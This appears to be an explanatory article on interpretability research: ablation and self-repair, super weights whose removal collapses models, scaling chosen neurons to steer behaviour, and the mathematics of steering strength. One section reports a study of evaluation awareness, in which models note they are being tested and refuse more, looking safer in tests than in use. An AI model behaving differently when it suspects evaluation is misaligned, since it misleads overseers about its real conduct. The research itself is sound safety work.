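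A unit with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes 0 at λ = 1 and 2 at λ = 0. It would look dormant in the intact model and active after an ablation, even though its response to the core had not changed. The dormant heads in GPT-2 small could be units like this. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could reach in that circuit followed the law, all with negative γ. Their evidence for feed-forward neurons comes from a single task with a one-word answer, so it does not show that all self-repair works this way. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the effect to normalization, far below the earlier figure of 30%. That may be because swapping one natural activation for another does not necessarily shorten the residual stream.

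On either account, a small ablation effect shows only that the model can work without the unit on the inputs tested. Ablating the unit together with its suspected backups, or freezing the later parts, is a better test of whether the model normally uses it. Rushing and Nanda think the problem is less serious for finding circuits, which only requires knowing whether a part matters. The most important parts have effects so large that partial repair rarely hides them, but borderline parts may be misclassified.

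### A few units that can destroy the output

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of units whose removal ruins a model. They searched 21 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, in two stages. First, they added random noise to the vectors of a 30-token text 100 times and ranked every unit by how much its activation changed on average. Next, they zeroed the top unit, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

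The paper uses "neuron" more broadly than usual, counting every output coordinate of every module, including the attention matrices and the down-projection. Most of the critical units were outputs of the down-projection, each of which is one entry of the vector that a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream. Each of these units corresponds to a row of the down-projection matrix, rather than a column as a neuron usually does, so zeroing one removes what all the neurons in that layer write to that entry. The paper's headline count of three units among 1.1 billion is doubtful. Its figures imply about 230 million units in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the module outputs in a model of that size total a few million.

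Zeroing a few units together can do far more damage than zeroing any one of them. Qin and colleagues zeroed four units in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and its perplexity rose from 17.74 to 1.58 million. They then tested every smaller combination of the four on a slightly different sample, where the intact model's perplexity was 17.92. Zeroing one unit raised it to between 18.1 and 18.5, and zeroing the worst set of three raised it to 24.9. They also asked a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.738 with one unit zeroed, 0.457 with two and 0.000005 with three, at which point 30,697 other tokens ranked above it.

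Tests on 16 texts in five languages identified the same three units in that model. Critical units were also found in an instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Switching off the same units in two related base models destroyed those models too, so the dependence on these units probably arises in pretraining.

### Reading perplexity after an ablation

Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities p that the model gives to the tokens that really come next:

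perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. A model that spreads its probability evenly over its vocabulary gives each token a probability of 1 divided by the vocabulary size, so its perplexity equals the vocabulary size. A model with a perplexity above that does worse than guessing at random.

| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Uniform guessing, about |
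|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 | 152,000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 | 152,000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.74 | 1,580,000 | 128,000 |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ | 256,000 |

After ablation, Gemma-7B's average ln p for the correct token is about −50, while uniform guessing would give about −12.5. The model does worse than guessing because it puts almost all its probability on wrong tokens, typically scoring the right token about 50 logits below the top one. Qin and colleagues attribute this 20-order-of-magnitude rise in perplexity to a 72-billion-parameter model, but it occurred in Gemma-7B, and perplexity in their 72B model rose by a little over three orders of magnitude.

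The collapse does not happen in every model. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the search needed 45 units to raise perplexity tenfold, and it had not reached a hundredfold rise after 1,000. A perplexity of 101 means serious damage but is still far better than chance.

Perplexity depends on the average log probability of the tokens, so a few terrible predictions can dominate it. If ln p is −2.3 on 90% of tokens, which alone would give a perplexity of 10, and −50 on the other 10%, the overall perplexity is about 1,200. Reading the model's output helps to show what happened. The ablated Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered every question with a string of backslashes and scored exactly zero on all seven benchmarks, including one with ten answer options, where random guessing would score about 10%. The benchmark accepted answers only in a fixed format, so the zero shows that the model could no longer write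 a valid answer, but not how much it still knew.

### Super weights and massive activations

Deleting even a single weight can have a similar effect. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that it could raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude. Most of these super weights are in the down-projection. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the published super weights in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a four-option science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The test counts the most probable of the four given answers as the model's choice, and a model that can no longer write may still be able to rank them.

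Super weights are connected to massive activations, which Sun and colleagues described in 2024. These are entries of the model's internal vectors that are far larger than the rest and stay nearly constant whatever the input. According to Graphcore Research's summary of the 2024 paper *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, a massive activation usually comes from multiplying one activation by one super weight. A super weight is the entry of the down-projection matrix where a neuron's column crosses a coordinate's row, so zeroing a down-projection output also removes the effect of any super weight in its row.

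Size alone does not identify a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five other models and found no measurable effect. In OLMo-1B, they instead recorded which weights produced the largest activation spikes, and found the same nine on all 1,000 texts they tried.

### Why so few units matter so much

There are several partial explanations but no full one. According to the Graphcore summary, super weights hold down the probability of common words such as "the" and "and". *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) approximates a layer as a matrix and traces unusually long token vectors to the input direction that this matrix stretches most. This may help explain how the large values arise, but not why later layers need them.

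Qin and colleagues attribute the sudden collapse to a tightly coupled circuit in which the remaining units can partly compensate until all are gone. Another possible explanation is normalization. Suppose a residual stream has four entries of 30 and the rest of the vector has a length of 1. The total length is about 60, so normalization shrinks the rest to 1/60. Zeroing three of the large entries halves the total length, so the rest reaches the next layer twice as large as usual. Zeroing all four makes it 60 times as large. Normalization, which offsets a small loss in self-repair, would then be giving the later layers values outside the range they received in training.

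An experiment by Qin and colleagues fits this account. They multiplied the seven critical units in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by different factors. Perplexity was 5.5 for the intact model, 6.1 at a factor of 0.5, 2,194 at 0.3, 3.85 million at 0, and only 26 at −1. Reversing the sign of a large entry leaves the vector's length about the same, while zeroing the entry shortens it, so the later layers appear to depend more on the size of these values than on their sign.

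Other results count against this explanation. Zeroing up to 1,000 units ranked by activation size raised perplexity only modestly, although that ranking should easily find massive activations. Removing one normalization layer at a time from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct did not prevent the collapse, and perplexity stayed between 67,000 and 3.8 million. This second result is weaker evidence because the other normalization layers remained.

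A model may depend on a super weight's function more than on the weight itself. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post about OLMo-1B, reports that a small trained patch to one row of weights recovered around 93% of the performance lost by deleting a super weight. The patch spread the deleted weight's function across other weights in the row rather than restoring its original value.

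## Does scaling chosen neurons control behaviour?

Changing a chosen set of neurons can control a model's behaviour, though the evidence is much stronger for some sets than for others. In one experiment, holding about 0.3% of a model's neurons at fixed values almost eliminated a particular kind of remark from its output. In another, changing a single neuron moved a model between "buy" and "sell". But neurons that predict a behaviour well can have little influence over it, and changing thousands of neurons affects the model whichever ones are chosen.

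### Finding candidate neurons

A large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so researchers usually rank them before testing any. Most rankings start from two sets of text, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not.

The simplest ranking compares a neuron's average activation on the two sets. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, divide the difference by the spread of the activations, which gives a measure called Cohen's d:

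d = (average with the behaviour − average without it) / standard deviation

If a neuron's activation averages 2.0 with the behaviour and 1.4 without it, and the standard deviation is 0.5, then d is 1.2. Dividing by the standard deviation stops neurons with naturally large activations from dominating the list. It can also rank neurons highly when their activations are always tiny, so some researchers set a minimum activation.

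Another method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the behaviour from the activations. Logistic regression gives each neuron a weight, adds up the weighted activations and converts the sum into a probability. Adding an L1 penalty, which makes the training loss grow with the total size of the weights, drives most weights to exactly zero. The few neurons that keep a weight are the candidates. Gao and colleagues found their hallucination neurons this way, using each neuron's share of its layer's output in place of the raw activation:

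contribution = length of a·v / length of the layer's output

A neuron with a large activation but a short write direction v therefore scores low. The score ignores the activation's sign, so −3 counts the same as 3.

Neither method considers how the neuron affects the output. A gradient does, because it relates the activation to some chosen score, such as the logit of "buy" minus the logit of "sell". For small changes,

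change in score ≈ (a′ − a) · gradient

The best ranking therefore depends on the planned intervention. Han and colleagues' ranking suits interventions that use activations from a paired prompt. Scaling an activation a by a factor s changes it by (s − 1)·a, so the right ranking for scaling is by activation times gradient. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.1, scaling it by 3 should raise the score being differentiated by about (3 − 1) × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. For a constant shift, the gradient alone is enough. Park and colleagues summed it over token positions to find their investment neuron.

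The approximation holds only near the normal activation, so a gradient can miss neurons that control a behaviour only when their activation is changed a lot. It also gets worse as researchers change more neurons at once. In the discussion of *do we need sparsity afterall*, a forum post about the small model Gemma 2 2B, the experimenter reports that changing about five neurons in the late layers was sometimes enough to flip the model's decision. The ranking was less useful for large groups, because the neurons' individual effects no longer added up to their combined effect.

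### What a fair test needs

Each of these methods returns a list of neurons even when none of those neurons controls the behaviour, so the test that follows must be able to show that they don't. Feng and colleagues give a good example of such a test in their study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Their models write out their reasoning before answering, and some write remarks such as "This appears to be a test." Earlier work had linked these remarks to more refusals of harmful requests, which would make a model look safer in tests than it is in use.

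The team collected reasoning from QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on a benchmark of harmful tasks, and another language model marked the sentences that mentioned a test. For each neuron, they compared activations inside those sentences with activations elsewhere in the same pieces of reasoning, so the request and topic were the same for both. They ranked the neurons by the absolute value of d and selected between 1,000 and 30,000. While the model wrote new replies, they held each selected neuron at its average activation from outside the marked sentences. This is mean ablation, not scaling, but the same design would work for scaling.

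With 5,000 neurons, the share of replies that mentioned a test fell from between 12.6% and 51.8% to 1.4% or less on every model and benchmark in the main experiments. Neurons selected on one benchmark also worked on others, so their effect did not depend on the first benchmark's wording.

As a control, the team picked random neurons from outside the 50,000 highest-ranked, with the same number in each layer as the selected set. Holding each one at its own average hardly changed the rate of remarks. Matching by layer is necessary because a difference between the two groups could otherwise come from the layers they are in. A change in an early layer passes through more of the later computation, and activations differ in size from layer to layer.

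The random neurons mattered even more when the team looked for unspoken awareness. The team built a probe that separates test-like from ordinary text in the residual stream and applied it to prompts before the model had written anything. Holding 30,000 selected neurons at their averages lowered the probe's score by 1.98, and doing the same to random neurons lowered it by 1.07. So more than half of the drop came from changing that many neurons in those layers, regardless of which ones.

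This control matches the number of neurons but not the size of the change. The team selected neurons that shift strongly when the model mentions a test, so holding them at their averages probably changes the residual stream more at those moments than holding random neurons does. A stricter control would also match the length of the vector the intervention adds.

A fair test also needs a measure of text quality, because a broken model that writes only gibberish would never mention a test and so would pass. Feng and colleagues found no change in accuracy on general benchmarks. They also varied the number of neurons, much as other researchers vary a scaling factor, and found a side effect. On the harmful tasks, intervening on 1,000 neurons cut the remarks substantially and left refusals near their usual rate. With larger sets, the remarks were already close to zero, but refusals kept falling.

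Missing remarks could not explain all of this. On a fixed set of questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention, refusals fell from 56.5% to 46.4% with 30,000 selected neurons, against 54.5% with random ones. Feng and colleagues found that the selected neurons' write directions often align with a refusal direction, the average difference in the residual stream between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers. They therefore tried a modified intervention. If Δ is the change to a layer's output and r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, they applied

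Δ − (r · Δ) r

which leaves the output's component along r as it was. Remarks about tests stayed rare, and about half of the lost refusals returned. They attribute only 4% to 10% of the loss to the missing remarks, 48% to 57% to the change along r, and the remaining 39% to 47% to weaker unspoken awareness or other internal changes.

### Do hallucination neurons cause hallucinations?

Gao and colleagues asked whether a small set of neurons produces hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a model. Two later studies reached different conclusions about the same kind of neuron.

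For each model, Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They trained the probe to distinguish tokens that state a wrong answer from correct answers and filler words. They chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's trivia score with the selected neurons suppressed, so that the probe would avoid neurons the model needs for answering.

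Each probe kept at most 0.35 neurons per thousand. Across six models, the probes recognised wrong answers to new trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for probes trained on the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions and mostly worked on questions about invented things, although the Llama-3.1-8B probe did worse there than its random baseline.

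The scaling experiment measured something else. Gao and colleagues suspected that a model invents answers because it tends to go along with whatever the user seems to want, and they called this over-compliance. They scaled the neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four forms of it:

- answering questions with a false premise, such as one about the feathers of cats
- adopting false information supplied in the prompt
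- abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it
- helping with harmful requests

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor s, with an average slope of about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of s, compliance rose by roughly 7 to 9 points over the whole range. But some models complied less at intermediate factors, and in Gemma 3 4B the tendency to give in to doubt first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues think that strong amplification probably pushed the model's internal state out of distribution at those points. Garbled text could also explain the drops, because a garbled reply to a harmful request would count as a refusal.

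Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for the probe but describe no such baseline for the scaling, so part of the trend could come from amplifying any neurons in those layers. The measure for false information in the prompt is also ambiguous. The model was told to answer from the text it was given, so a higher score could mean better instruction-following.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the search in six domains: trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and faulty code. They measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random wrong answer above a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes averaged 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in the others. In one model, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, which means it usually scored right answers above wrong ones.

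Vaddi and Vaddi then multiplied the activations of each domain's neurons by 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3 in three models, using 200 new questions per domain. Setting the neurons to zero raised the share of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316). A change that large would be common by chance. Tripling the activations lowered the share by 0.06 points. Scaling random neurons also had almost no effect. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination but do not control it.

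Their test may have been a hard one for any intervention on so few neurons. In five of the six domains, the model picks from fixed options, so a small push changes the answer only when the options are nearly tied. Choosing the wrong answer about faulty code is also not really the same as making up a fact. The write-up has some inconsistencies too. For example, it gives a total of 917,000 neurons for Llama-3.1-8B, but the 32 layers of 14,336 neurons it lists add up to about 459,000.

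Cavus and colleagues tested two models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and its medical version MedGemma, on trivia and biomedical questions. Their probes selected only four to ten of Gemma's neurons for each set of questions. Setting nine of these to zero lowered Gemma's trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. A McNemar test, which compares how many answers changed from right to wrong with how many changed the other way, gave p < 0.001. They read this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons from the same layers.

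Their results support a weaker conclusion. If the neurons caused hallucinations, removing them should have raised accuracy, but it fell. Doubling them also lowered accuracy, to 49.0%, and both changes lowered it in MedGemma. This looks more like general disturbance than two-way control. The McNemar test compares the changed model with the unchanged one, not with a model in which random neurons were changed. Changing random neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy to 48.2%, more than half of the drop seen with the selected neurons. In MedGemma, changing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while changing the selected ones lowered it by 0.9. Cavus and colleagues did not test other abilities and say they cannot rule out general damage.

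| | Gao and colleagues | Vaddi and Vaddi | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour measured | Compliance, in four forms | Wrong answers in six domains | Right answers to trivia (Gemma) and biomedical questions (MedGemma) |
| Models scaled | 6, with 4 to 70 billion parameters | 3, with 3 to 8 billion | 2, with 4 billion |
| Neurons set to zero | Compliance generally fell | +0.2 points (p = 0.316) | −2.4 and −0.9 points |
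| Largest factor | 3: compliance generally rose | 3: −0.1 points | 2: −0.6 and −1.9 points |
| Random neurons | Baseline for the probe only | About 0 | −1.4 and +1.8 points |

Cavus and colleagues also checked whether the probe had found a unique set of neurons. Of the 22 neurons selected from Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the set. When the team repeated the selection on resampled data, on average only 45% to 69% of the neurons chosen in either of two runs were chosen in both. When they used a penalty that spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection was among the top choices.

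The L1 penalty makes this likely. If two neurons carry nearly the same signal, the probe needs only one of them, and chance variation in the data determines which one it keeps. Setting that neuron to zero leaves the other in place, so the model may behave much as before. This could explain how a probe that predicts hallucinations well can select neurons with almost no control over them. The self-repair found in ablation experiments would further weaken the effect of zeroing a neuron.

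The three studies show that a few neurons can be used to predict wrong answers on factual questions, although many other sets would probably predict them as well. Probes that Cavus and colleagues trained on trivia also worked on biomedical questions, with an AUROC of 0.868, so the poor transfer that Vaddi and Vaddi found may be largely because their six domains are so different. None of the studies shows that scaling the neurons gives useful control over factual errors.

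The claim about compliance is still open, because neither later study measured compliance. A direct test would repeat the four measurements, also scaling random neurons from the same layers for comparison, and check text quality. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing or amplifying neurons is not enough for effective control.

### Control with a single neuron

Park and colleagues measured behaviour and control on the same scale. They gave models equal amounts of favourable and unfavourable evidence about 427 companies and asked whether to buy or sell each stock. The score was

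bias = (buy − sell) / (buy + sell)

where "buy" and "sell" are the numbers of each answer. A score of 1 means that the model always buys, −1 that it always sells, and 0 that it does both equally often.

After using gradients to shorten the list of neurons, the researchers split the companies into two halves to test each remaining neuron. On one half they found the shift Δ that produced each target score, and on the other they measured how far the same shifts left the score from its target. In Qwen3-8B, an open Alibaba model with about 8 billion parameters, shifting the best neuron could move the score from −1 to 1, with a typical error of 0.038. The real error is probably a little larger, because they used the second half both to choose the best neuron and to measure its error.

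The score moved steadily in all five models, and the individual companies moved together, so the movement did not come from only a few of them. In two models a positive shift led to more selling instead of more buying, which only reflects the neuron's orientation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B could not reach either extreme, because its written reasoning still ended in mixed decisions even under strong shifts. Setting the score to zero changed 29.6% of the decisions in Qwen3-8B and 32.5% in Llama-4-Scout, both of which had leaned towards buying.

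Park and colleagues found that the shift did more than make the word "buy" more likely, which alone could have produced these scores. Given the same evidence, the model stressed different points in its explanation, and when it could search for information, it looked for different things. The effect also stayed stable in long prompts, where a written instruction to lean one way gradually weakened. The model showed no systematic loss on seven benchmarks of general and financial ability.

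Other neurons also work. Four of the five best candidates in Qwen3-8B, including the chosen one, covered the full range, and the fifth covered most of it. With each of the five, 98% to 99% of replies still gave a valid decision. As with the hallucination neurons, the search found a usable way to control the model's leaning, but not a single place where the model stores it.

One project tested every neuron in a model instead of ranking them first. It pushed each of the 442,368 neurons up and then down, one neuron at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" after each change. The neuron count matches Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

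Each neuron could produce such a reply up to twice, so between 17,110 and 34,220 neurons did so at least once. A model is unlikely to have this many neurons dedicated to its identity. More likely, the usual answer is easy to disturb, and a strong enough push in any of many directions will change it. Some replies may also have changed by chance, if the model sampled its words at random.

The sweep is a useful baseline for judging claims about single neurons. A researcher who tests thousands of neurons and reports the one with the most striking effect should expect to find something. The evidence for the investment neuron is stronger, because its effect grew steadily with the shift and carried over to companies not used to set it.

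### Does a neuron have one job?

How precisely scaling neurons can control behaviour depends partly on how many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. An often-cited neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. If that is right, scaling such a neuron will unavoidably affect the other concepts it helps represent.

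Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this view, which he had helped to establish, in an October 2026 essay titled *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In a summary reprinted in Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215*, he says that the evidence for arbitrary mixing "was misread". According to extracts in the newsletter thezvi, his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B found that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%.

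He reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V-shapes. It also responds to fox faces and pointed flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. He calls the general pattern recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds related uses during training. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

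In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. A neuron passed if a short explanation written by GPT-4 accounted for more than half of the variation in its activation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The percentages differ because the second standard is easier to meet. It requires a theme that connects a neuron's strongest responses, while the first required predicting its activation across all text. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since a sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four points.

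Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised a related objection. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that researchers can be sure they know everything a neuron does. Others, including staff at OpenAI, called the essay a historic advance. Cammarata describes it as a working hypothesis, with a technical paper to follow.

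If he is right, amplifying a neuron should have fewer unrelated effects than researchers feared, which would make behaviour easier to control. But its related uses can also cause problems. Amplifying the "do it yourself" neuron might also affect its response to "iy", which would not help a user who wanted more advice on home repairs.

A neuron's effects can also be broader than the text that activates it suggests. Feng and colleagues found that the write direction of one test-related neuron promotes words including "test" and "testing", while another's promotes words including "refuse" and "avoid". A neuron that activates when the model suspects a test and then promotes caution could count as having one job, but switching it off changes both what the model says about tests and how often it refuses.

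Many behaviours also involve more than one neuron. Cammarata regards "deception" as a useful first label, but expects the parts of a model that contribute to it to have a finer structure. To scale deception down, a researcher would have to find those parts and learn what each one does.

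## How does the next-word distribution change as the coefficient grows?

As a steering coefficient grows, most words first gain and then lose probability, until a few words hold almost all of it. Which words these are depends on the steering vector, and at extreme coefficients it no longer depends on the prompt.

Anthropic publicly demonstrated a model with skewed output in May 2024, based on research in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates the residual stream as a sum of directions called features. Fewer than 300 of its millions of features were active on an average token. One feature in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers clamped it to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as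 the bridge. The feature is inactive on prompts unrelated to the bridge, so clamping it there adds a fixed multiple of its direction to the residual stream, as a steering vector does.

The public could talk to this model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, it mentioned the bridge in reply to most queries. When a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It answered a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

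The prompt still had an effect here, since the output was still a love story. At a higher strength, the prompt can lose its influence. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) describes steering the same model with a feature for awareness of gender bias and asking it to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". At a steering factor of 0, the model listed several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it gave one ending with "she" and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about men going into elementary school teaching.

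### The simplified model

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived mathematically how the distribution changes between mild and extreme steering. They proved their main results for a simplified model, then compared them with the behaviour of eleven real models.

In the simplified setting, the vocabulary falls into separate concepts of equal size. One example has three lower case letters, three upper case letters and three Greek letters. Every context (the text before the next word) contains words from only one concept, though the next word can come from another. Each word has one probability after any context from its own concept and a lower one after any other context.

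The simplified model has no attention, feed-forward blocks or normalization. It stores one freely trainable vector h for each context and multiplies h by a matrix W to get the logits. The researchers assume perfect training, so that the softmax of these logits gives exactly the word frequencies in the data. This is realistic for such a simple task, as a model they trained in this setting reached a loss of 1.3318, against a theoretical minimum of 1.3317.

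The steering vector is again a difference of averages, taken over equal numbers of contexts with and without the target concept:

v = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

Adding α·v to h changes the logits to W·h + α·W·v. Because v is a difference of averages, W·v is the average logits with the concept minus the average logits without it. Under perfect training, each logit is the natural logarithm of the word's probability plus a constant that is the same for every word in that context. Steering therefore raises the logit of a word z by α·M(z), again plus a shared constant, where

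M(z) = (average of ln p(z) with the concept) − (average of ln p(z) without it)

The softmax ignores constants shared by all words and turns a sum of logits into a product of probabilities. The steered probability of z is therefore

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(α·M(z)) / (sum of p·exp(α·M) over all words)

Here p(z) is the probability of z in the unsteered model, which depends on the prompt, while M(z) depends only on the steering vector. Suppose the target concept is joy, and "laughter" has a probability of 2% after every joyful context and 0.1% after every neutral one. Then M("laughter") is ln 20, or about 3. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the word's weight by 20, and a coefficient of 2 multiplies it by 400. Dividing every word's weight by the sum of all the weights makes the probabilities add up to 1.

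If a context's logits equal the average over contexts without the concept, steering with α = 1 changes them to the average over contexts with the concept. A larger coefficient extrapolates beyond that average.

### Why most words rise and then fall

This example uses invented numbers. The prompt is "This morning I felt", only four next words are possible, and the vector steers towards joy.

| Coefficient α | "tired" (M = −1) | "hungry" (M = 0) | "glad" (M = 1) | "joyful" (M = 2) | Average M |
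|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.288 | 0.238 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.203 | 0.749 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.090 | 0.903 | 1.90 |

At α = 1, for example, the four weights are 0.4·exp(−1), 0.3, 0.2·exp(1) and 0.1·exp(2), or 0.147, 0.300, 0.544 and 0.739. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.730, gives the probabilities in the table.

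The probability of "glad" rises from 0.200 to a peak of about 0.315 near α = 0.91 and then falls to 0.090 at α = 3. Its weight never stops growing, but the weight of "joyful" grows faster and eventually dominates the sum. The general rule is

rate of change of p_α(z) = p_α(z) · (M(z) − average M)

where the average uses the steered probabilities. A word gains probability as long as its M is above the average and loses it afterwards. The average itself always rises with α, because its rate of change is the variance of M, which is positive unless M is the same for every word. It therefore passes each word's M exactly once, and each word has a single peak.

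The words with the highest and lowest M are exceptions. Those with the highest M ("joyful" in the table) gain probability at every coefficient, because the average M never exceeds theirs. Those with the lowest M ("tired") always lose probability. The probability of "hungry" peaks at α = 0, where the average M is already 0, so steering in either direction makes it less likely.

In the simplified setting, every word of the target concept has a positive M and every other word has an M of zero or less. As the coefficient grows, the probabilities of the other words therefore peak before those of the target words. The coefficient at which each probability peaks also depends on the prompt, because the prompt sets the starting probabilities, which determine the average M.

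In the simplified model, the word with the highest M eventually overtakes every word with a lower M as α grows, even if it starts with a low probability. Its probability relative to a word whose M is lower by 1 grows by a factor of about 2.7 for every unit of α, so if it starts out 1,000 times less likely, it overtakes that word at α = 6.9. As α grows without limit, all the probability goes to the word with the highest M. If several words tie for the highest M, they share the probability in proportion to their original probabilities.

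### The probability of the whole concept

As the coefficient grows, the probability of a single target word such as "glad" can fall, but the total probability of the concept's words keeps rising. In the example, the combined probability P of "glad" and "joyful" follows an S-curve.

| Coefficient α | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.009 | 0.059 | 0.300 | 0.741 | 0.951 | 0.993 |
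| ln(P / (1 − P)) | −4.7 | −2.8 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.9 |

The bottom row gives the log-odds of the concept, which rise by 1.9 to 2.0 for each unit of α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that their slope is always

(average M of the concept's words) − (average M of all other words)

This is positive in the simplified setting, so the probability of the concept can only rise as α grows. Because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, the curve flattens near 1 when α is large and near 0 when α is very negative. The slope can change slightly with α, so the curve is a somewhat stretched version of the standard S-curve.

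Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derived the same shape in another way in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat the model as having a degree of belief in a concept, where steering shifts the log-odds of that belief by a fixed amount per unit of strength and examples in the prompt also shift them. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make certain statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98.

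The same coefficient can seem weak on one prompt and powerful on another because the same shift in log-odds changes a word's probability by different amounts, depending on its starting value. A shift of 2 in the log-odds raises a probability of 0.7% to 4.7%, but raises one of 27% to 73%.

The probability of any other concept falls to zero at both extremes of α if none of its words has the highest or lowest M. The paper's text describes such a concept as returning to its unsteered probability, but the formula and the proof give zero. An earlier theory by Park, Choe and Veitch predicted that the probabilities of unrelated concepts stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the difference partly to that theory's stricter assumptions, which place different concepts at right angles to each other. They accept that the probability of a concept nearly at right angles to the steering vector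 may barely change in practice.

### The cost to prediction

Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts real text. For small coefficients, the theorem gives

rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M under the unsteered model's predictions, averaged over contexts. The slope of the cross-entropy curve is the average M after steering minus the average M before it. At α = 0 the two are equal, so the curve starts out flat. The average M then rises at a rate equal to its variance, so the curve bends upwards in both directions.

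In the example the variance is 1, so the formula gives a rise in cross-entropy of 0.5 at α = 1 and 4.5 at α = 3. The exact rises are 0.55 and 3.80, which multiply the perplexity by 1.7 and 45. The quadratic formula overestimates the rise at α = 3 because the average M can't go above 2, the value for "joyful". Beyond α = 3, each extra unit of α adds a little under 2 to the cross-entropy.

The variance is zero only if M is the same for every word, in which case steering changes nothing. So in this setting, any steering that has an effect makes the model worse at predicting text on average. It can still improve predictions on particular texts. For example, when the next word is "joyful", a coefficient of 1 lowers the loss on that word from 2.30 to 0.85.

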